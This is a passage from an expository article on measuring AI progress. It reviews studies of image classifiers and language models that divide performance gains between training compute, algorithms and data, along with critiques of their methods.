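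Defenders of the simple shares can reply that the shares describe which inputs grew, not why. The rearranged formula also assumes that causation runs mainly from productivity to investment. When investment instead raises productivity, for instance because new methods arrive built into new machines, the formula overstates productivity's contribution to growth.

This objection applies to AI almost unchanged. A better algorithm gets more capability out of each chip, and more capable models attract customers and investors whose money pays for larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this loop from capability to revenue to training compute and back.

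In the earlier example, compute grows by a factor of 10⁶ and algorithmic efficiency by 10⁴, so algorithms have a log share of 40 per cent. If developers double their training compute each time effective compute rises tenfold, the 10¹⁰-fold rise in effective compute leads to ten doublings, or about a factor of 10³. The other factor of 10³ in compute growth comes from other causes, such as cheaper chips. Without better algorithms, compute would have grown only about 20,000-fold, and 57 per cent of the logarithmic growth in effective compute would have been missing. The log share therefore understates the importance of algorithms by 17 percentage points.

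The doubling is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real response. Investors, rather than customers, have supplied most of the money AI companies spend, so the response depends heavily on what investors expect future models to earn. A better algorithm could reduce spending if developers wanted only a fixed level of capability, but compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown rapidly, so this is unlikely to have been the main effect. Some credit may also have to move from algorithms to compute, since developers need compute to find and test new algorithms.

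### Progress that favours one input

In Solow's formula, A raises the productivity of capital and labour in the same proportion, but real inventions often favour one of them. If firms replace workers with machines, the cause may be cheaper machines or a technology that makes machines more useful. Dhawan and Gerdes (1997) warn that any departure from the method's assumptions goes into the residual as measurement error, and that a single series of national data cannot separate the possible explanations. Even so, if statisticians update the weights every year, the residual still measures the average improvement across inputs, but it does not show how much the same technology would have helped an economy with a different mix of inputs.

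In AI, the counterpart is a scale-dependent algorithm, which helps large training runs more than small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the consequences with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T)·T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A is 10⁶ but T is only 10³. Capability is 10⁶, and dividing by T gives an apparent algorithmic efficiency of 10³. If developers then increase compute tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold, and the residual rises tenfold even though the algorithms have not changed.

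Abramovitz raised a similar possibility for the American economy. If a larger economy allows more specialised work, growth in total labour and capital will itself raise productivity, and the accounts will include that gain in the residual.

Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Had compute been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, and might have found them. Economists call innovation that responds to such incentives directed technical change. If this effect is strong, progress without more compute would be faster than an estimate based on the history of scale-dependent algorithms.

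### Income shares and competition

Solow's use of income shares as weights assumes competitive markets. A firm with market power can charge more than its costs, and the extra profit may appear in the accounts as income from capital. Suppose this raises capital's measured share from 0.3 to 0.4. If capital grows three percentage points faster than labour, the combined contribution of capital and labour is 0.3 points too high and the residual is 0.3 points too low. Economists can instead use shares of cost, which requires good data on the cost of capital, or estimate the weights statistically, which requires more than one series of national figures.

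The simple AI model avoids this problem because the effect of compute comes from a scaling law, not from income. Researchers can measure that effect by training several models with the same algorithm and different amounts of compute, whereas economists cannot rerun the American economy with more machines. The problem returns in studies of what causes algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* weights researchers and the compute used in experiments by their shares of spending, which is correct only if companies choose the cheapest effective mix of the two.

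### Missing units and prices

National accounts can add cars to haircuts by weighting each by its price, so 3 per cent growth in output has a meaning that doesn't depend on any theory of what caused it. AI capability has no comparable unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks, puts models on a single scale, but the size of a point is a convention. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines capability as *e* raised to the power of a model's ECI score, and finds that 1 per cent more compute raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. If it used 2 instead of *e*, the figure would be about 4.5 per cent for the same models.

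Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, try to build something closer to a national account. They estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the physical capacity it bought grew by more than 200 per cent a year. To adjust for quality, they use the falling price of access to models at a fixed level of performance, along with estimates of algorithmic progress. Because their measure of output already includes those estimates, dividing its growth between compute and algorithms would partly reproduce them.

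Prices are also of little help in weighting the inputs. Chips have a market price, but companies develop most of their algorithms and much of their data internally, and rarely report what either cost. Even a full set of prices would show only what companies paid for each input, not how much it contributed, since an idea that costs little to develop can save a great deal of compute. Researchers therefore have to estimate the weight on compute from curves fitted to the performance of actual AI models.

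## Statistical studies of image classifiers, 2012–2022

In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such curves to image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a photograph. Theirs was the first study to use Shapley values to divide AI progress among compute, algorithms and data. Researchers had used the same main test, ImageNet, for a decade. It has 1,000 categories of object, 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and another 50,000 for checking the results. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet named the right category for 62.5 per cent of the photographs. By 2022 the best models did so for a little over 90 per cent.

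### A formula with two limits

Erdil and Besiroglu worked from 124 models, recording the accuracy, year, training compute and number of training images of each. They took at most three models from any one paper, and left out later copies of old models, which might have benefited from newer software. Apart from random error, their fitted formula is

accuracy = σ(u)·σ(w)

u = 0.889 + 0.159·t + 0.154·ln(compute)

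w = 1.783 + 0.019·t + 0.063·ln(images)

Here t is the number of years since 2012, and compute and images are multiples of what AlexNet used. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. The fraction σ(u) rises with effective compute, and σ(w) with effective data. Because the formula multiplies them, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Even with unlimited compute, a model's accuracy can't exceed σ(w). For AlexNet, t and both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 61 per cent.

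The terms in t represent algorithmic progress, which is again a residual. They cover whatever made later models better than earlier ones with the same compute and number of images, including any improvement in image quality.

The step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a much deeper network from 2015, is the easiest to follow because both learned from the same 1.28 million images. A sixfold rise in compute reproduces the split that Erdil and Besiroglu published for this pair. The formula then predicts these accuracies:

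| | Algorithms of 2012 | Algorithms of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's compute | 60.7% | 68.8% |
| Six times AlexNet's compute | 65.3% | 72.3% |

Compute adds 4.6 points if it is counted first and 3.5 if it is counted last. On average, it accounts for about 4.1 of the estimated 11.6 points, or 35 per cent, and algorithms account for the other 65 per cent. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a measured gain of 12.8 points, from 62.5 to 75.3 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu's table lists 23.7 points for this pair, but that must be an error, since the rest of the table implies 13.8.

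### Why the share for algorithms fell

Erdil and Besiroglu compared eleven pairs of well-known models. Algorithms get between 25 and 71 per cent of the improvement, compute between 29 and 50 per cent (the paper's text gives a looser 30 to 55), and data up to 28 per cent. Three of the pairs show the range:

| Pair | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
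| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNeXt-101 is a 2016 refinement of the ResNet design. BiT-L is a much larger network of the same general type, which Google trained on about 300 million images. ViT-e is a very large vision transformer, a design that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

Algorithms get a smaller share of the credit in the later pairs, even though the formula assumes they improve at a constant rate. Its coefficients make three years of new algorithms equivalent to about a 22-fold increase in compute. AlexNet and ResNet-50 are about three years apart, and compute grew only about sixfold between them, so algorithms get most of the credit. ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L are also about three years apart, but the published shares imply that compute grew more than a thousandfold between them,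 and the number of images grew more than 200-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress because they had too few early models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn that the true pace may have varied. With the rate held constant, algorithms' share fell because developers began to scale up much faster, so the results are not evidence that researchers were running out of ideas.

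Epoch AI summarised the study as attributing roughly 45 per cent of progress to compute, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to data. That is a fair description of the whole decade, since the split from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a vision transformer from 2020, is 44, 44 and 12. It doesn't fit the later years, because algorithms account for at most 35 per cent in the six pairs that start from ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101.

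Experiments on the later designs also suggest that scale mattered more by then. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that the design needed two to four times less compute than ResNets for the same performance. That saving is small beside a thousandfold increase in compute, and it may have arisen partly because the ResNets used for comparison were weak. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a strong network of the older, convolutional type on about four billion images. It reached 90.4 per cent on ImageNet after roughly 110,000 core-hours of initial training on Google's chips. They estimated that a vision transformer that scored 90.2 per cent would have needed 120,000 on the same chips, and concluded that compute and data matter most once a design is sensible. However, their convolutional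 network was also a recent design, so the experiment does not measure progress since 2015.

Better training methods improved accuracy even when the network's design stayed the same. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained the unchanged ResNet-50 with newer methods. Their shortest procedure raised accuracy from 75.3 to 78.1 per cent, using smaller training images and a little over half of the original number of operations. Their longest procedure reached 80.4 per cent, with about twelve times as many operations as the shortest. Anyone who compared only the 75.3 and 80.4 per cent results would therefore attribute to better algorithms some of the gain that came from more compute.

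### Saving compute or saving data

In the formula, a better algorithm can reduce the compute needed (through u) or the number of images needed (through w). Erdil and Besiroglu found that compute savings explain four to eleven times as much of the improvement as data savings. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, for example, 60 of the 65 percentage points attributed to algorithms come from saving compute and 5 from saving data.

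The evidence on data efficiency is weak. More than half of the models were trained on the same 1.28 million images, so the effect of a larger dataset is hard to estimate. Developers who used more images also usually trained on a different collection first and then adjusted the model to ImageNet, but the formula counts all images equally. The estimated yearly effect of algorithms on data efficiency therefore ranges from a fall of more than a third to almost a fourfold rise. Compute-saving progress is easier to detect because its interval excludes zero, though narrowly.

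### How fast algorithms improved

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Over ten years, the central estimate implies that effective compute grew about 11,000-fold, and the interval implies growth of between 26-fold and about 15 billion-fold.

Hernandez and Brown had already measured progress on ImageNet by retraining old and new models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. That rate lies inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval, but it also depends on details such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet got within half a per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a factor of 30.

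Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the gap between nine and 16 months to the low target that Hernandez and Brown chose, which was AlexNet's accuracy. They show that the estimated halving time shrinks from 7.7 months for a target of 60 per cent accuracy to about 20 days for 88 per cent. But AlexNet's accuracy is close to 60 per cent, and 7.7 months is still less than half of 16, so the target can't explain much of the gap. They also point to faster software for running chips, which Hernandez and Brown's count of operations leaves out. Erdil and Besiroglu could have captured this speedup only for models whose compute they had inferred from training time.

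### How secure the shares are

The published shares have no error margins, but they are uncertain because the coefficients behind them are. The formula uses 0.159 for the yearly effect of algorithms on compute efficiency, and the reported interval is 0.028 to 0.212. With the other coefficients held fixed, algorithms would account for 30 per cent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 at the low end of that interval and 71 per cent at the high end. The true range is probably wider. Compute increased over time, so a smaller yearly effect of algorithms would usually come with a larger effect of compute, which would lower the share for algorithms further.

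The sample was too small to fit the formula reliably. Very different sets of coefficients fitted the sample almost equally well, and in about 5 per cent of simulated datasets the coefficients for data took unrealistic values. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added priors, assumptions that pull each coefficient towards zero unless the evidence is strong. Such priors tend to spread an effect evenly between inputs that move together, so they may have pushed the estimates towards equal credit for compute and algorithms, although Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately kept them weak.

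Most developers had not published their training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate it. When they worked from training time, they often assumed that the chips ran at 30 per cent of their top speed. Random errors in these estimates would usually make the estimated effect of compute too small. The time trend would then absorb some of that effect, and the share for algorithms would be too high.

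Another problem is that the formula lets accuracy approach 100 per cent, although some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 test photographs and found errors in about 12 per cent of the original labels. A classifier that always gave the true answer would be marked wrong on those photographs. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, note that the best models already exceed 95 per cent on improved labels. If scores flatten because of bad labels, the formula may understate how much compute and data helped the largest models.

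Models can also learn ImageNet's labelling mistakes. EVA-02, a later classifier, agrees with the original labels on 91.3 per cent of the photographs that show at least one ImageNet category. Volkov and colleagues' figures imply that nearly three of those percentage points come from matching wrong labels. Training methods that suited ImageNet's quirks would have inflated the share of progress credited to algorithms, as any tuning to a benchmark would.

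The formula also does not account for scale-dependent algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that suggests such algorithms matter in vision. In it, a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when limited to the compute of a 1989 network. Gundlach and colleagues argue that scale-dependent algorithms account for most of the measured algorithmic progress in language models, but they did not test image classifiers.

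No later study appears to have redone the attribution for vision, so the only Shapley estimate for image classification ends with the models of 2022. Ho and colleagues adapted the approach to language models in 2024. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reused the nine-month doubling time as its only data point on efficiency in computer vision. Recent work listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which runs to September 2026, concerns language models, AI agents and automated research.

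## Statistical studies of language-model training, 2012–2023

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They also estimate that growth in compute improved performance more than better algorithms did. Their numbers differ somewhat between the March 2024 preprint and the final paper, which they presented that December at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

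### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho and colleagues needed a measure of performance that researchers had used for the whole period, so they chose perplexity on three standard collections of text: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The two WikiText collections come from Wikipedia and share the same test articles, so in practice there are two tests. They gathered about 400 results from more than 200 papers and from 25 models that they tested themselves. About 231 of these results included everything the formula requires: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters (N) and amount of training data (D). They left out distilled models and models that look up stored text, because these scale differently. For the main analysis, they kept at most three models from any one paper.

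They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let its terms for model size and data shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better algorithms reduce the penalties for a small model and for limited data, respectively. A developer who keeps N and D fixed but uses algorithms a year newer gets the same loss as if N had grown by a factor of e^(a/α) and D by a factor of e^(b/β). Since compute is about 6ND, the product of these two factors is the yearly growth in effective compute.

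In the final version, Ho and colleagues estimate that α = 0.083, β = 0.030, a = −0.001 and b = 0.038. Better algorithms therefore had no measurable effect on the model-size term and reduced the data term by about 3.7 per cent a year. Loss responds so weakly to data in this fit that a developer would need about 3.5 times as much data to match one year's reduction. On these rounded figures, effective compute doubles every 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues give a median of 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

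### Choosing among ninety versions

Many other formulas would have been reasonable. Ho and colleagues tried 15, each with six strengths of a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, for 90 combinations in all. Some formulas let better algorithms improve only the use of parameters or only the use of data. Others gave each test its own constants, or let better algorithms change the exponents α and β.

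Ho and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among the versions. They fitted each version to all the language models except one, predicted the loss of the one left out, and repeated this for every model. The version they chose has separate values of A and B for each test but the same exponents and time trends for all tests, and it accounts for about 91 per cent of the variation in the left-out results. They preferred it to the version with the smallest errors, which needed two more coefficients and gave a different rate of progress for each test.

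The versions of the formula give different estimates of how fast algorithms improved, and the final paper pools them. The pooled median is 7.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, which the abstract rounds to 2 to 22. The preprint's abstract gave 5 to 14 months, and Epoch AI's online summary repeats it. This range is a 95 per cent interval for the preferred version alone, so it does not account for uncertainty about the formula. The final paper also corrected some errors in the data.

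The central estimate barely changed in several checks. It was 5.5 months after allowing for the size of each model's vocabulary, and 5.4 months after including E, which the chosen version sets to zero because the data were insufficient to estimate it.

How data was counted mattered more. Ho and colleagues define D as the size of the training dataset, although some developers trained on the same text hundreds of times. If D is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats, the doubling time falls to 3.0 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.9 to 22. They prefer dataset size because repeating the same text brings diminishing returns, but under this definition 6ND understates the compute of models that made many passes over their data.

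Changes in how researchers tested models are another source of error. Ho and colleagues argue that these changes are unlikely to explain the trend, because one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent. But they also say that switching from whole words to fragments of words could lower perplexity by about 30 per cent in an otherwise unchanged model, which would look like more than three years of progress. The switch happened roughly once, around the time of the first GPT models, so it could distort the trend for some years but not explain all of it.

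### Two ways to divide the credit

The simpler of the study's two splits compares total growth from 2014 to 2023. If the required compute halves every 7.5 months, it halves 14.4 times in nine years, so algorithms contribute a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues compare this with a gain of about a million-fold in compute, which makes compute's share of the combined growth 58 per cent on a log scale.

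The figure for compute is imprecise. Ho and colleagues also write that compute doubled every six months, which implies growth of only about 260,000-fold in nine years, while a chart in the final version shows 17 million-fold. This makes little difference to compute's log share, which is 56 per cent with the lower figure and 62 per cent with the higher one. The speed of algorithmic progress matters far more. At the slow end of the 90 per cent interval, algorithms would have contributed a factor of only 28, and compute's share would be 81 per cent. At the fast end, algorithms would have contributed a factor of about 10¹⁹, and compute's share would be 24 per cent, though Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of that end.

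Their second split uses Shapley values to divide the fall in predicted perplexity between two particular models. The earliest models in the comparisons are a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one token at a time while updating a running summary, and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that retains information for longer. The "Transformer" is a 2018 model of the same general type as GPT-3. In this table, compute combines the shares for larger models and larger datasets:

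| Pair | Compute (preprint) | Algorithms (preprint) | Compute (final) | Algorithms (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% | 57% | 44% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% | 76% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% | 90% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

The often-quoted range of 60 to 95 per cent of progress from compute, and 5 to 40 per cent from algorithms, covers all twelve pairs in the preprint. The final paper repeats this range, although the lowest share for compute in its revised table is 57 per cent. The pair that changed most was the 2012 network and GPT-3, for which the share for algorithms rose by about five percentage points. Ho and colleagues describe the Shapley values as illustrative, because the values come from the central estimates alone and have no error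 margins.

### Why the two splits differ

The log share describes an average trend over nine years in which compute grew about fourfold or fivefold a year, whereas the Shapley values describe pairs of models. Between the models in some pairs, resources grew much faster.

Larger datasets and better use of data act on the same term of the formula, so comparing their published shares of the improvement gives a rough estimate of how fast datasets grew. In that term, a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as about 3.5 times as much data. Between the 2012 network and GPT-3, larger datasets account for 26 per cent of the improvement and better use of data for 24 per cent, which implies that datasets grew nearly fourfold a year. Between the 2018 transformer and GPT-3, the shares are 30 and 7 per cent, which implies growth of more than a hundredfold a year. Algorithms had little time to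 improve between these two models, while developers moved from small standard collections to a large part of the web.

Accounting for model size also raises compute's share of the progress. In the fitted formula, better algorithms barely change the model-size term, so the formula attributes all of that term's reduction to compute. Larger models account for 63 per cent of the improvement from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The log share cannot reflect this, because it weights every doubling of effective compute equally, whether it comes from a larger model, more data or better algorithms.

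The same arithmetic explains why algorithms get a smaller share in the later pairs. As in the study of image classifiers, the main formula assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the share falls because compute and data grew faster. Ho and colleagues also considered whether researchers made one great advance with the transformer and only smaller ones later, or whether the flow of new ideas slowed. To test for a change of pace, they let the rate differ before and after a cut-off date, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after every cut-off, but the difference was large only for 2017. This is some evidence against a slowdown, though the sample was too small to detect a modest one.

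### The transformer's contribution

Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect of the transformer alone. They added a factor that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same percentage, then calculated how much extra compute an older design would need to reach the same loss. In the preprint, a transformer has 4.6 per cent lower loss than another design with the same size, data and date, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7). The final version raises the gain to 9.6 (90 per cent interval 4.3 to 34.5). On a logarithmic scale, this is a fifth to a quarter of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress.

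In the final version, the estimated gain from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data is a factor of 1.25 at the compute used for GPT-2 and 1.6 at that used for PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. The preprint's estimate was a factor of 2 to 4.

Other evidence suggests the transformer's gain could be larger. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, although three years of other improvements contributed to that figure. Three of Ho and colleagues' alternative formulas also gave much larger estimates than their preferred one. Transformers may also do relatively better on long passages, and the study does not control for passage length.

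The preferred formula also assumes that the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage and does not make it fall faster as compute grows. The estimated gain therefore changes little with scale, from 8.4 at 10²² FLOP to 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP in the final version. If, as Ho and colleagues suggest, the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute, its true contribution is larger than 9.6.

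### Separating compute from time

Ho and colleagues list the correlation between compute and release date among their main limitations, and their results show the difficulty in several places.

They refitted the formula to 1,000 random resamplings of the data. When the estimated trend for the use of parameters was high, the trend for the use of data was low, and vice versa. The sum of the two trends was more stable, and exceeded zero in 94.9 per cent of the refits. The data are therefore stronger evidence that algorithmic progress occurred than of what kind it was. Anson Ho, the study's first author, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters, while the overall rate stayed fairly stable.

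When Ho and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that were not transformers, they could no longer tell whether algorithms had improved. When they replaced N and D with total compute, they estimated that compute had very little effect and that effective compute doubled every one to five months. They rejected this version because it predicted poorly and treated a model with a single parameter as being as good as a balanced model with the same compute. The result still shows how easily a fit can attribute gains from compute to the passage of time.

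The problem should be less severe for the later years, because the sample contains models of many sizes from 2018 onwards. Comparing old and new models of similar size can then, in principle, separate the effects of algorithms and compute. A reader makes this point in the comments on Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay that criticises the eight-month estimate, but adds that the correlation between algorithms and compute still makes the results very noisy.

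### A gain that nobody observed

The estimate of a 22,000-fold saving in compute comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years. No model in the sample matches an older one while using even 10,000 times less compute. Ho and colleagues reply that such a pair should not be expected, because early researchers are unlikely to have trained models with enough compute for a saving of that size to be visible.

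Ho and colleagues looked for smaller savings by finding later models that matched a particular older one. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 transformer, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later one, halved every 16.6 months. Both rates are within the wide interval but slower than the central estimate. If they had held for nine years, the total gain would have been about 600-fold or 90-fold, respectively, and compute's log share would have been 68 or 75 per cent. Each rate is based on only a handful of models and depends on the choice of reference model, so they did not rely on these estimates.

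The more serious difficulty is that the value of an algorithm can depend on scale. Ho and colleagues warn that recent methods may bring little benefit to very small models, and that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. Today's methods therefore could not be expected to cut the computing power needed to train 2014's models by a factor of 22,000.

Byrnes argues that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of the method, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute even if nobody improves an algorithm after the switch. Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar view after running experiments to account for the 22,000-fold gain.

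Ho and colleagues compared several formulas by cross-validation. The average squared error was about 0.063 for a formula with no algorithmic progress, 0.057 for one with no time trend but separate exponents for transformers, and 0.047 for their preferred formula. The switch to transformers thus explains only part of what the time trend captures.

Adding a time trend to the separate exponents reduced the error to 0.044, slightly lower than the preferred formula's, although Ho and colleagues write that the preferred formula outperformed the versions with varying exponents. The difference is small and could be chance, but the data do not rule out a transformer advantage that grows with scale. If that advantage is large, part of the 22,000-fold gain is an interaction between algorithms and compute, and splitting that part evenly between the two would raise compute's share above 58 per cent.

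### Better data and later training

As in most such studies, the time trend includes better training data, and Ho and colleagues say they cannot separate better data from better use of data. In the online essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute does not explain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and specially written text, on which they spend large sums. In his newsletter article, Anson Ho largely accepts Millidge's point and attributes most of the recent efficiency gains to data.

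It is less clear whether better data explains the 2024 study's results. Byrnes expects expert-written examples to raise scores on benchmarks and practical tasks more than they improve the prediction of ordinary text. About 85 per cent of the models had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text. When Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to those models alone, effective compute doubled every 5.7 months, close to the main estimate. Early models often trained only on that text, so differences in data quality among them can't have mattered much.

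For large models, however, the choice of training text clearly affected test results. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a model of 1.3 billion parameters in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, without enlarging the dataset, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. At their estimated rate of 10 per cent a year, that is almost four years of progress. Part of the gain presumably came from making the training text more like the test text.

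Counting data quality as a third factor, rather than as part of the residual, would reduce the share credited to algorithms in the narrow sense but leave compute's share unchanged.

The 60 to 95 per cent range applies to the prediction of text and leaves out post-training, the techniques that developers apply after pre-training. These techniques can greatly improve a model's usefulness without making it better at predicting Wikipedia articles, so a measure based on useful tasks would probably attribute more of the progress to algorithms. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which includes post-training, estimates that the compute needed to match earlier models fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year in 2023–2025, compared with about threefold in Ho and colleagues' study.

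### Differences between developers

The formula assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could make Ho and colleagues' estimate far too high or far too low.

If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit overestimates how much extra data lowers loss, because it accounts for the amount of data but not for differences in developers' algorithms. The yearly improvement from algorithms then looks equivalent to only a little extra data, so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low.

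The bias is reversed if developers with better algorithms use less data. Whitfill gives the example of a company whose methods are good enough to beat its rivals with a modest dataset, so it has no reason to pay for a larger one. Data then appears less useful than it is, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high.

To gauge the possible error, Whitfill simulated results using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample, with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between a developer's dataset size and the hidden quality of its algorithms was 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill cautions against taking it too seriously.

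Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of data suggest which case applies, because hidden differences between developers cannot affect their results. In such experiments the exponent β is about 0.37, while Whitfill takes it to be about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. With the higher exponent, the 3.7 per cent yearly reduction in the data term would be equivalent to about 11 per cent more data instead of 3.5 times as much. Whitfill provisionally concludes that Ho and colleagues may overstate the rate of progress by a factor of nine. If the rate were nine times slower, the 22,000-fold gain would become threefold, and compute's log share would rise from 58 to 93 per cent.

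The factor of nine is probably too high, because the two exponents measure slightly different things. In the experiments, β describes how quickly loss approaches a floor, E, that more data cannot remove. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no floor, so its exponent describes the fall in the whole loss and has to be smaller. When they added a floor, the exponent stayed about the same, but this was a weak check because the fitted floor was close to zero on the main WikiText test. They attribute the low exponent to the range of their sample. Most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where curves with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Whitfill also acknowledges that the two figures could differ for many reasons besides selection.

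In the February 2026 newsletter article, Anson Ho nevertheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agreed that some laboratories clearly have better algorithms and data than others. He also reported that Whitfill had found a bug in the study's code, but that fixing it made little difference to the numbers. He still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, because other methods and individual comparisons between models give similar rates. But most of those estimates also come from models whose developers chose how much compute to use, so Whitfill's objection applies to them.

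## Regressions on benchmark scores, 2022–2026

People use language models to answer questions and write code. Since 2022, developers and testers have published enough benchmark scores for researchers to run regressions on tasks closer to these uses than predicting the text of Wikipedia articles. Mertens and colleagues ran a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and they attribute most of the progress at the frontier to compute. From the same regression, however, they attribute the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability entirely to better methods.

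### One regression for 809 models

The benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. Mertens and colleagues corrected the scores for lucky guesses, converted them to log-odds and fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.789·log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect represents methods that spread through the whole field, and it takes one value for each of three release periods. The developer effect represents whatever one company consistently does better than others, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The model effect is the remainder.

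Dividing any of these effects by 0.789 gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. With compute and developer held fixed, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is about 3.5-fold per year, close to the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training.

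Ho and colleagues had assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which Whitfill criticised. The developer effects relax this assumption, and they are large. Microsoft gets about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, while DeepSeek gets only about twice as much. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from other companies' compute. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft produced training text for its phi-4 model with GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI. The usual count of phi-4's training compute omits the compute used to train GPT-4o.

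Compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, developer effects 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent. The other 47 per cent is specific to individual models. This figure is high partly because many of the models are variants of one another. The 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data are based on only 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues gave variants the training-data count of their base model, so compute can't explain why two variants of the same base model score differently. Among 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45 per cent of the variation.

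### The best model and the cheapest adequate one

Mertens and colleagues used the regression to compare two pairs of models. One pair consists of the top scorers in the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6 per cent). The other consists of an early model that scored at least 15 per cent, Google's Flan-UL2, and the smallest later model from a major developer to do so, Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table shows how much each factor changed the log-odds, with rounded figures:

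| Factor | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

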